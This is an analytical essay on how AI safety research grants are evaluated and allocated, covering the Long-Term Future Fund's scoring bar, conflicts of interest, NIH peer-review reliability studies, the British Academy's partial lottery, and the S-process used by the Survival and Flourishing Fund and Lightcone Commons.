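Another evaluator more often compared an application with a typical grant that was only just worth making. If the typical grant cost $20,000 and a new applicant asked for $50,000, the evaluator would ask whether two grants like the new one would do more good than five like the typical one, since either set would cost $100,000. The evaluator could then account for cost without putting a number on the value of either grant.

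Numbers are most useful when a grant has a countable result. Open Philanthropy estimates years of healthy life for health grants and the reduction in suffering for farm animal grants. It varies the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes, and doesn't expect a precise answer.

The estimated expected value of speculative theory depends mostly on the evaluator's guess about how likely the theory is to eventually matter. If an evaluator puts that chance somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the expected value at the top of the range is 50 times the value at the bottom, whereas halving the cost of the grant only doubles the value per dollar.

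An estimate can still help with narrower questions, such as whether a grant changes what happens. Caleb Parikh considered a request from Conjecture, an AI safety company, for $72,827 to hold a workshop in Japan. Conjecture might have paid for the workshop anyway, in which case the grant would have freed up money for something less valuable. The workshop might also have given the company influence that Parikh wasn't sure it should have. He treated the grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but warned that the figure wasn't particularly reliable.

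### Where the funding bar lay

Evaluators scored applications from -5 to +5. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, by Zhang and Parikh, explains that they were mainly judging how likely an application was to reach the funding bar, not estimating its value. They scored applications clearly above or below the bar less carefully, so the difference between 4.5 and 3.5 means little.

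The funding bar was an average score of 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. Bergal had calculated that the first increase would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, if evaluators had scored consistently. Zhang and Parikh sorted real applications by score, chose some at random and combined them into fictional ones to show donors what their money would fund. The table gives one example for each amount that the fund might raise over six months.

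| Money raised | An application that the fund could then also afford |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year for a highly recommended PhD graduate in theoretical computer science to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000) |
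| $7.5 million | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to start on a new topic after an earlier training grant without substantial results ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000) |

The bar of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million rows. The two people in the table who had already had a chance to prove themselves are in the bottom rows, below even the bar of 2.5. A few fictional examples can't establish a pattern, but they fit what Gleave told Collman. A newcomer can be promising without results, but someone who has already had a grant has to explain a lack of them.

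Zhang also said that a common type of applicant near the bar was a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some sign of interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Their mentor might be excited about the project while the fund's evaluators were not. He thought the median application of this type would fall slightly below 2.5 and just above 2.0.

In late November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases, based on applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. One applicant wanted $60,000 for six more months of independent research into whether language models can tell the past from the future, and whether this could help them deceive people. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and had expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150.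 The application was still borderline, although this record is much stronger than that of Zhang's typical borderline applicant in 2023.

The other requests ranged from $6,000, for someone with a full-time job to do interpretability research at weekends, to $175,000 for three years of a PhD. Three people jointly asked for $65,000 to spend three months building a test of how strongly language models pursue goals. Most of the nine applicants already had publications or experience running an organisation.

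The fund didn't say which of the nine it had accepted. A reader asked which they were, and whether requesting 10 to 25% less money would have made a difference. It might have for someone just below the bar, because evaluators compared benefit with cost.

### Insiders and conflicts of interest

Habryka counted Tegan McCaslin's existing ties to the community in her favour. She received $30,000 in 2019 after leaving AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He argued that helping someone who had already earned the community's trust find a new role took fewer resources than starting with an equally skilled outsider, who would need a few years to learn how the community worked and show that they could be trusted. He had read only a little of McCaslin's research and said it wasn't the reason for the grant, but that he would read much more if she applied again after six months.

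This makes sense for one grant, because trust takes time to build and McCaslin needed an income while she looked for a role. But if every evaluator follows the same reasoning, outsiders have to spend years building trust without funding, and the fund never finds out how good they might have been.

Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 to do research, lived in the same house as Habryka, the main person recommending the grant. Habryka disclosed this and said he hadn't seen concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement and competence that an outsider could verify. He relied partly on a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who had asked for money to hire Flexman.

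When Zhu recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn to improve his technical skills, Lynn was living with him and helping with odd jobs, which lasted about six weeks. To compensate, the fund published a second opinion from Habryka, who cited Lynn's success in mathematics competitions and his help with summer programmes for gifted students. This was a real check because competition results are public, but Habryka also already knew Lynn, so the second opinion came from the same social circle.

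In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) proposed formal rules for handling evaluators' personal ties to applicants. Evaluators would have to withdraw from decisions about a close relative, a current partner or anyone who had been their partner in the past year. They could still vote on a housemate's application if the fund publicly disclosed the connection. They would also have to disclose close friendships, but not ordinary ones. The draft suggested about four hours a month spent together as a guideline for what counts as close.

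One commenter thought this too lax and said evaluators should withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Habryka replied that often only one evaluator knew enough to investigate a grant in a reasonable time. If that person withdrew, the application would probably fail, and researchers would be worse off for having got to know an evaluator. He preferred to disclose conflicts and have the other evaluators examine those grants more closely.

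Another commenter suggested that the evaluator with the conflict of interest could still share what they knew and leave the vote to colleagues. Habryka answered that people who withdraw tend to stop arguing for a grant, and that a loosely connected team wouldn't have time to get the information from them. Hamish Hobbs described a third option, from the Australian public service, where a senior manager hears about the conflict, decides how to handle it and keeps a private record.

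Habryka was probably right that strict rules would have prevented the fund from making some good grants, given how little time it had. But his argument depends on that shortage of time, and doesn't show that an evaluator can judge a housemate fairly. For a grant like Flexman's, a colleague outside their social circle could have read some of his work and talked to a referee who had nothing to gain.

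The fund's applicants came largely from the same community as its evaluators. In the September 2023 question session on CEA's forum, Parikh looked briefly at where about 200 applicants had heard of the fund. Roughly 50 to 60% had heard of it through the effective altruism community, including its forum, local groups, events and personal contacts, and another 10 to 15% through programmes such as SERI MATS. Zhang said the fund had supported few people from developing countries mainly because few had sent relevant applications.

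These figures show who applied, but testing whether evaluators favoured insiders would require comparing success rates for insiders and outsiders with equally good work. The figures do suggest that part of the selection took place before evaluators saw any applications. Daniel Eth, another evaluator, thought the field was losing many capable researchers, particularly academics, who might work on alignment but didn't feel at home in the community around it.

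### How the early grantees did

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the November 2018 and April 2019 grant rounds at least two years later. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and compared what he found with what he would have expected. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because he had possible conflicts of interest. The remaining 23 funded organisations and events as well as individual researchers.

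| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations. This counts the six grants with very little information as failures. If all six had succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere himself gave a success rate of 30 to 40%. He found that disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately took risks in the hope of a few large successes.

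The categories depend on one person's expectations, so they don't measure how much good the grants did. A long shot that achieved very little can get a better rating than a promising project that did useful work. Outsiders can't check most of Sempere's individual assessments because he kept them private to avoid harming grantees, particularly if he had made a mistake.

Sempere did publish his assessment of Robert Miles, who had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, which nobody had measured.

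Grantees who already had experience of what they proposed to do seemed to do significantly better. This supports the evaluators' use of posts and earlier projects as evidence, but only weakly, because there were so few grants and there is no published breakdown. It also gives some support to a system in which people first show their ability through unpaid work, though Sempere noted that such a system has drawbacks.

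When Sempere found nothing online about a grant, he initially took that as a sign it had failed. But when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review, and suggested that future reviews could use the reports grantees were already sending to CEA.

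## Review panels and lotteries: how well evaluators can rank proposals

One main reader spent a few hours on most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. If more readers and more hours lead to better choices, then the field lost good research as well as time because it had too few evaluators. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do at small funds that rely on informal judgement, but researchers have studied the question at public science funders, which make thousands of grants and can count the papers that follow.

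Researchers have studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) most closely. *NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) describes how the agency handles applications for the R01, its standard project grant. Three members of a panel of scientists read each application and give it a first score. The panel then meets to discuss the stronger half of its applications, and every member scores those anonymously. NIH averages the scores and converts them into percentiles, with low numbers for the best applications. It usually funds applications in that order until the money runs out. At the time, about 20% of applicants succeeded, and the average grant was $1.7 million over three to five years.

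### How far reviewers agree

Outside researchers can't get the records of real NIH reviews, so Pier, Brauer and colleagues simulated the process in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, with several reviewers independently scoring and critiquing each one. The reviewers didn't agree on the applications' quality in either their scores or their critiques, and an application's outcome seemed to depend more on which reviewers it got than on what it proposed.

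One way to measure agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha, a measure of agreement among reviewers, equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before they call scores reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported an alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers in their simulated panels. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels but fell to −0.05 between them, so reviewers had moved toward agreement with their own panel but not with other panels.

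This warning also applies to small funds. If colleagues read the assessment by Lena's evaluator before they score, their scores will probably be close together. This agreement is weak evidence that the assessment is right, because a different lead evaluator might have persuaded the same colleagues to give a different score.

Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers used the scoring scale. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. A funder can correct for a reviewer's harshness if that reviewer has scored a hundred applications, but hardly if they have scored five.

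All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so the experiment tested whether reviewers could distinguish among good proposals. Agreement tends to be higher across a funder's whole pool of applications. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites correlations between reviewers of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* covers a large set of European Union research grants, usually with three experts per proposal, and found that the experts agreed closely even before discussing the proposals. The studies use different statistics, so the comparison is rough, but low agreement doesn't look inevitable.

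It isn't obvious how a funder could get reviewers to agree more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was related to factors such as the reviewers' experience and expertise, how similar they were to each other, and how deeply they reviewed. Several of the factors were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small.

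The other option is to add readers. If the scores of two single readers correlate at r, and readers make independent errors, then the average scores of two separate groups of k readers should correlate at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) cites a large study that put the correlation between two readers' scores (r) between 0.15 and 0.2. If r is 0.2, the average of three readers' scores has a reliability of 0.43. Ten readers raise that to 0.71, and reaching 0.8 takes 16. The Long-Term Future Fund had about 3,000 evaluator hours for 878 applications in its busiest reported year. Two extra readers per application, at an hour each, would have used 1,756 of those hours, and fifteen would have needed 13,170. A second or third reader is therefore a real improvement that a small fund might just have time for, but it would not bring the ranking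 close to reliable.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters whether their scores predict how the research turns out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test in 2015, using more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations to their papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Li and Agha compared researchers with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, so the panels seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have got from a CV.

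Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and were much more pessimistic. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds proposals with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If we pick one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

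Both findings can be true because they cover different ranges of scores. Li and Agha's data included grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile, and it is easier to tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one than from another strong one. Fang and colleagues did find that grants in the top two percentiles received more citations than the rest. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that, taken together, the two studies may mean panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak proposals but can't order those in between. NIH's cutoff usually falls in that middle range. Panels' success in identifying the top 2% may also partly reflect fame, if well-known scientists get both better scores and more citations.

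Fang and colleagues found that grants had about 9.6 fewer citations for each additional percentile point. A ten-point difference would mean 96 fewer citations, and the median grant had about 128. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because citations became more common over the same years that NIH's cutoff became stricter. But even half the difference would matter to an agency that makes thousands of grants a year. It is nearly useless for predicting how many citations a single grant will have, because citations vary so much. A fund that makes 25 grants a year is closer to predicting single grants than to averaging over thousands.

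Both analyses also leave out proposals that NIH rejected, so they can't show how well panels recognise very weak ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* seems to provide that evidence. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33 to 35% of the time for the best ones. Part of that difference would arise by chance, however. If two reviewers each passed one application in five at random, the second would agree with 80% of the first one's rejections but only 20% of the first one's passes.

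Citations are also a poor measure of much alignment research, because an important argument posted on LessWrong may get few of them. The NIH results therefore give Lena's fund only a rough idea of how hard prediction is.

### Lower scores for novel proposals

Adding readers reduces random error, but not a bias that the readers share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias by running a grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, so that they could distinguish harsh specialists from weak proposals. This is hard to do when proposals go to specialists in the same field, as they normally do.

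Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Boudreau and colleagues think this pattern reflects the limits of how people judge new ideas. It did not fit the other two explanations they considered, that evaluators were protecting their own interests or that unfamiliar subjects made the scores noisier.

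The experiment measured scores, not later results, and new ideas often fail, so the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. But a funder that wants a few large successes should be wary of requiring a high average score, because 16 readers who share a bias would reject a novel proposal more reliably than one reader would. The result also complicates Caleb Parikh's case for evaluators who work in the field, because they may understand an unusual idea better than a full-time evaluator but judge it more harshly.

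According to Azoulay and colleagues, Mario Capecchi asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work but thought the third, a way to change chosen genes in mammalian cells, was very unlikely to succeed. NIH funded the application and urged him to drop the third project, but he put almost all his effort into it. It worked, and when he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

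People rarely tell stories about researchers who ignored their reviewers and failed, so Capecchi's story can't show how often reviewers are wrong. It does show why it helps to let researchers choose their own work, as Oliver Habryka did with David Manheim. Capecchi could pursue the idea that mattered without convincing the panel of it, as long as the panel believed in him, or at least in two of his projects.

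NIH panels also want preliminary results, and Azoulay and colleagues write that applicants have often finished two of a proposal's three aims before they apply. Preliminary results make a proposal easier to judge, but expecting them favours people who already have money for experiments. The average time from a scientist's last degree to a first R01 grant rose from 7.25 years in 1965 to 12.8 in 2005. Longer training may account for some of the increase.

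### The British Academy's partial lottery

If panels can't rank the good proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which evaluators screen proposals for quality and the funder draws the winners at random from those that pass. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall (2016) argued for one at NIH. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, began a trial in 2022 with its Small Research Grants. These grants provide up to £10,000 for research expenses over at most two years, and both independent scholars and university staff can apply.

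Expert academics still read the applications and decide which meet the quality threshold. The British Academy then chooses at random which of those to fund. It wanted a simple, transparent procedure that would take less of the assessors' time, because the scheme attracted far more good applications than it could fund. It also hoped to reduce unconscious bias.

The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early results suggesting that winners came from a wider range of ethnic backgrounds and institutions. After four rounds, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants accepted the outcome more readily, which seems plausible because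 losing a draw is not a judgement on their work.

The increase in applications makes the other results harder to interpret. If more people from a group apply, more of them will win even if the assessors were never biased against them. The lottery may still have helped by persuading them to apply. To find out whether it removed a bias in selection, one would have to compare each group's success rate before and after the change. One would also have to check the screening stage separately, because assessors can be biased there too.

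A lottery also makes no use of whatever assessors know about the very best proposals. Suppose that 600 out of 1,200 applications pass the screening and there is money for 240. Each has a 40% chance, so even the best proposal would probably not be funded. If assessors can recognise the top 2% of all applications, the funder could give grants to those 24 directly and draw the other 216 winners from the remaining 576, whose chance would fall only from 40% to 37.5%.

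The lottery has not made the scheme fast either. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) set a deadline of 5 November 2025 and promised results by 15 April 2026. That is a response time of up to 161 days, nearly four times Lena's, because assessors still have to read all the proposals before the draw.

The British Academy has since extended the trial, and in autumn 2024 also introduced partial randomisation for seed funding in its network for early-career researchers. Two independent academics, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, are working with the academy to analyse the results. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%, up from 18% in the previous round.

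A lottery would suit some alignment grants better than others. It could settle close decisions about first grants, where an average of 2.67 may pass or fail depending on who happened to read the application. It would save little time at a fund whose evaluators spend most of their hours finding out who an applicant is. It would be a bad way to decide renewals. In Maurer and Scotchmer's model, with the numbers used earlier, if a researcher who had earned a renewal then had only a 40% chance of getting it in a draw, honest work would be worthwhile only if the researcher had a fundable idea in every period.

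### What applicants spend on applying

Choosing which proposals to fund takes applicants' time as well as evaluators'. Von Hippel and von Hippel surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who had applied for US federal grants. The average proposal took the lead researcher 116 hours and the other investigators a combined 55 hours. At a success rate of 20%, that comes to 855 hours of applicants' time per grant. Lena's form took a day, so at the Long-Term Future Fund's success rate of 30%, applications like hers would take about 27 hours per grant.

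Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get funded. The extra hours may still have helped, since people with weaker proposals may have worked longer on them, and the respondents were estimating their hours from memory. Past success mattered much more, though the sample was tiny. Of the 35 researchers who had won a grant in 2009 to 2011 and applied again in 2012, 17 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 15 who had won nothing.

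Critics of grant competitions usually treat the hours as waste. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, starts from a simple model that supports them. Suppose n equally good scientists compete for a grant worth v to each of them, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. Each scientist will then put in effort that costs them

v(n − 1) / n².

If five scientists compete for a $40,000 grant, each spends $6,400 worth of effort. Together they spend $32,000, or 80% of the grant. Since the scientists are equally good, the funder could pick one at random and get the same research without that effort.

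Myers then considers the case where writing a proposal improves the science. If each dollar's worth of effort produces more than a dollar of benefit to society, the competition does better than the lottery, and its advantage grows as competition increases. Scientists in an earlier survey said that about 38% of the time they spent on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. If the remaining time produces nothing of value, the useful hours must benefit society by at least 2.6 times the value of the scientist's time for the competition to do better. Myers considers this plausible, because most of the value of research goes to people other than the researcher.

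Myers's own evidence comes from a survey of 2,640 professors at US universities, who expected to spend an average of seven hours a week raising money. Once he accounted for the funding they expected, those who planned to spend more time raising money didn't plan to spend significantly less on research. Teaching and administration did cut into planned research time. But only about 3% of the professors invited to the survey completed it, and they were forecasting their next five years. The model also assumes that the best researchers write the best proposals, which Myers thinks is very likely untrue.

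Small funds therefore have reason to ask for work that applicants would have to do anyway. Even if Lena is rejected, explaining why her problem matters and what her first experiment would be may improve her project, but writing a long budget justification won't.

AI tools weaken the link between a proposal and the effort behind it. Starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline, NIH (2025) limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year. It said AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain the review system. At von Hippel and von Hippel's average of 171 hours per proposal, 40 proposals would take over three years of full-time work. NIH also doesn't consider an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any of its sections.

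NIH's limit on applications per researcher, still in force in 2026, covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, with exceptions for training and conference grants. NIH counts an application in the year its advisory councils consider it, so deadlines from 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027 count towards 2027, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. The limit will affect few people, since von Hippel and von Hippel's respondents submitted about one proposal a year. It stops one person from submitting a very large number of proposals, but reviewers' workload would still grow if everyone submitted slightly more.

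In June 2026, NIH asked for comments on a separate limit on how many research project grants one person can lead at once. According to UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator*, the options were two, three or four grants. NIH estimated that a cap would free $1.3 billion to $3.5 billion for another 1,900 to 5,200 researchers.

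## The S-process and Lightcone Commons: many evaluators sharing one pool of applications

NIH panels average their members' scores, and the Long-Term Future Fund did the same, so a proposal that one evaluator loves and two others find dull will usually fail. In the S-process, each evaluator instead controls a separate share of the money, and an algorithm combines their rankings into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has long used it to give away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, helped develop the software. It ran its own programme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023, and in July 2026 opened Lightcone Commons, a platform for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

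### How rankings become grants

Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each project. This value usually falls as a project gets more money, because the first dollars pay for the most important things. Suppose an evaluator values Lena's first $30,000 at 8 points per dollar, because it would just about cover six months, and her last $10,000 at 4 points per dollar. The same evaluator values the first $50,000 for a small organisation at 6 points per dollar and anything beyond that at 3.

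The algorithm assigns each dollar to the highest value still available. If the evaluator has $60,000, Lena and the organisation get $30,000 each. If the evaluator has $90,000, the organisation gets $50,000 and Lena gets her full $40,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know the budget in advance, which helps because funders can join, leave or change their minds until the end of the round.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Say one funder is giving away $2 million and another $6 million. The smaller funder is willing to give a researcher up to $100,000, and the larger up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000, with the smaller funder paying $25,000 and the larger $75,000, and the larger funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

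| | Funder with $2 million | Funder with $6 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $125,000 |

The smaller funder was willing to pay $100,000 but paid only $25,000, so it has $75,000 left for the next project on its list. Evaluators split costs by the same rule, so Habryka tells them to rank considerably more projects than their own budgets would cover.

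Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains why donors need a rule like this. Investors want to invest first because early money buys more of a company, but donors would rather give last, because they can spend their own money on things that only they care about if someone else pays for the project.

The rule doesn't quite remove that temptation. If the smaller funder left the researcher off its list, the larger one would pay the whole $150,000, and the smaller funder would save $25,000 without leaving the researcher worse off. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has evaluated four rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that people can game the procedure a little, but thinks others would notice. That seems right for a handful of funders who know each other's interests, but gaming would be harder to spot among hundreds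 of strangers.

Funders who don't want to rank projects can rank evaluators instead. A funder might assign money to one evaluator, Alice, until her next choices look no better than those of another evaluator, Bob, and then to both of them. Habryka estimates that a round takes a funder two or three hours if they bring along an evaluator they trust, about ten if they have to get to know the evaluators first, and about 50 if they pick projects directly.

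Lena's scores of +4, +3 and +1 left her just above or just below the bar. Under the S-process, the evaluator who gave her +4 could fund her without persuading the other two. This should help unusual proposals, which tended to get lower scores in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

It also makes a weak project more likely to find a backer. If each of seven evaluators had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a weak project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. On Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto the resulting grant. But evaluators have limited budgets, so if they back a weak project, they have to give up something else they wanted to fund.

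### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Its main round had twelve evaluators: six with a general budget, three for projects on freedom, and three for projects on fairness. Individuals can apply only if they already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf and is legally responsible for it. Lena would therefore have to find a charity willing to sponsor her before she knew whether she would get a grant.

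Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, at least 132 days later. The fund says a full round takes about six to eight months, long enough for Lena to finish her six-month project.

Renewal is also uncertain. Grantees have to submit a new application, past funding doesn't guarantee more, and the evaluators change every round. If successive groups of evaluators disagree as much as the simulated NIH panels did, good work on the first grant may not help a researcher much in getting a second.

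The 2026 round was also overloaded. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter. Each evaluator was supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Together, the twelve evaluators could spend about 108 minutes on each application, roughly half of what the Long-Term Future Fund could spend in its busiest reported year.

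In practice the time was less evenly spread. At least one evaluator investigated each application, while the others only had to become familiar with it. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that. He still felt short of time in 2026, partly because the procedure required him to return repeatedly to every application for small tasks. He couldn't keep track of them all, even with extensive notes, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

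Lightspeed Grants was much easier for individuals to use. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* (2023), it accepted people and projects without a charitable sponsor, and Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants who needed one. Lightcone Infrastructure also held a co-working call for people who might otherwise put off applying. Tallinn was again the main funder. About five evaluators, chosen for their general reasoning ability and for knowing many of the applicants and referees, assessed the applications.

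Lightspeed Grants aimed to decide on applications within 60 days. One commenter on *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* liked the project but thought the name should be reserved for grants made in about 24 hours. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding total of $21.29 million included $9.62 million of Lightspeed recommendations.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which announced its closure the following month, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund offered about $2 million each. Mowshowitz expects many more donors soon, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI become able to sell their shares. Most will be busy and have no experience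 evaluating grants.

Individuals can apply without arranging a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* explains that staff decide whether an individual's work counts as charitable and fiscally sponsor it if it does. Some funders can also pay for work that doesn't count, through a company that contracts with the recipient.

Where the applicant lives can still be an obstacle. Habryka warned that sending grants to Russia or India is close to impossible. A researcher in India suggested paying for research as a service instead, since Indian law treats such payments differently from foreign donations. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it, but the warning was still on the application page in November.

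The form asks what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and how the project is set up. Applicants can keep editing their answers after submitting. Habryka's team also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund and two other platforms, Manifund and Grantmaking.ai, and let the applicants update them. Anyone who applies to a more specialised fund through Lightcone Commons' page *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* also enters the common round. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied.

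This could save applicants a lot of work. If Lena applied separately to three funders, each with its own form, she would spend about three days applying. But she would also get three chances, and if each funder had a 30% chance of funding her and they decided independently, she would have a 66% chance of getting at least one grant. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can read and answer each other's comments, so one damaging comment may put off several possible backers. Comments can also carry over to later rounds, which should help a grantee who did well and wants a renewal but could hurt one whose first project was slow to produce results.

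Habryka expects new evaluators to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting to know the applications and explaining their views to funders, and another 20 to 30 hours on each round. They don't have to attend meetings or look at every application. Mowshowitz had just been overloaded, so he sensibly planned to ignore most projects outside his main interests.

The change also removes a protection for applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund assigned every application it considered to at least one evaluator, but on Lightcone Commons an application may get no thorough evaluation. Only the platform's screening staff are certain to read it, and they add several one-to-five-star ratings and subject tags.

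A reader asked Habryka whether the staff would judge projects by their own criteria before the evaluators saw them, and how much this would affect where the money went. With thousands of applications, the effect could be large. Evaluators can ignore the staff's star ratings, but someone with 25 hours has to choose what to read first, and may never get to an unknown applicant with two stars. Lena would be better off if evaluators also read a random sample of low-rated applications, which would show how often the staff missed good ones.

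### AI tools for evaluators

Applications on Lightcone Commons also come with a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The score may help evaluators notice mass-produced proposals, like those that led NIH to limit applications. But it is poor evidence about a single researcher, who may have had good ideas and used AI to improve their English.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund used AI in perhaps five to ten ways in its 2026 round, according to a commenter involved in the process. One tool compared evaluators' notes with a checklist of seven features that had made past notes useful, and suggested improvements. It was optional, but an evaluator had described it to Habryka as though it were a required rubric. Lightcone Commons instead gives evaluators some tools of its own and a generous allowance for using language models, and lets them decide how to work.

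Mowshowitz found that the AI tools helped a lot and thought much larger gains would be easy to achieve, though this is one experienced user's impression and is mainly about efficiency. AI can search 200 applications, compare them and remind an evaluator what each one proposed. But much of the evidence the Long-Term Future Fund used to judge people with little published work came from conversations and private references, which a model can't find in the application.

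### Money before the decision

The Survival and Flourishing Fund decides on grants only a few times a year, so it uses speculation grants to help people who can't wait. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, who can approve these grants without waiting for the round. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

Speculation grants also act as a filter. An application needs one to be guaranteed consideration in the main round, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Evaluators can add applications without one, but rarely do. The filter saves evaluators time, but it means an applicant usually has to persuade someone who makes speculation grants first.

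When the evaluators later recommend less than an applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put these excess payments at $0.59 million.

Lightcone Commons dropped the filter but kept the early money, which it calls direct grants. A funder gives a budget to someone they trust, and that person can make grants immediately. If the next round also supports the project, the money it assigns first refills that person's budget. Suppose a direct grantor gives Lena $10,000 in September and the October round assigns her $30,000. The grantor's budget gets $10,000 back and Lena receives the other $20,000, bringing her total to $30,000. If the round assigns her only $6,000, all of it goes to the grantor's budget and Lena keeps her $10,000. If it assigns her nothing, she still keeps the $10,000,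 and the grantor has $10,000 less to give to others.

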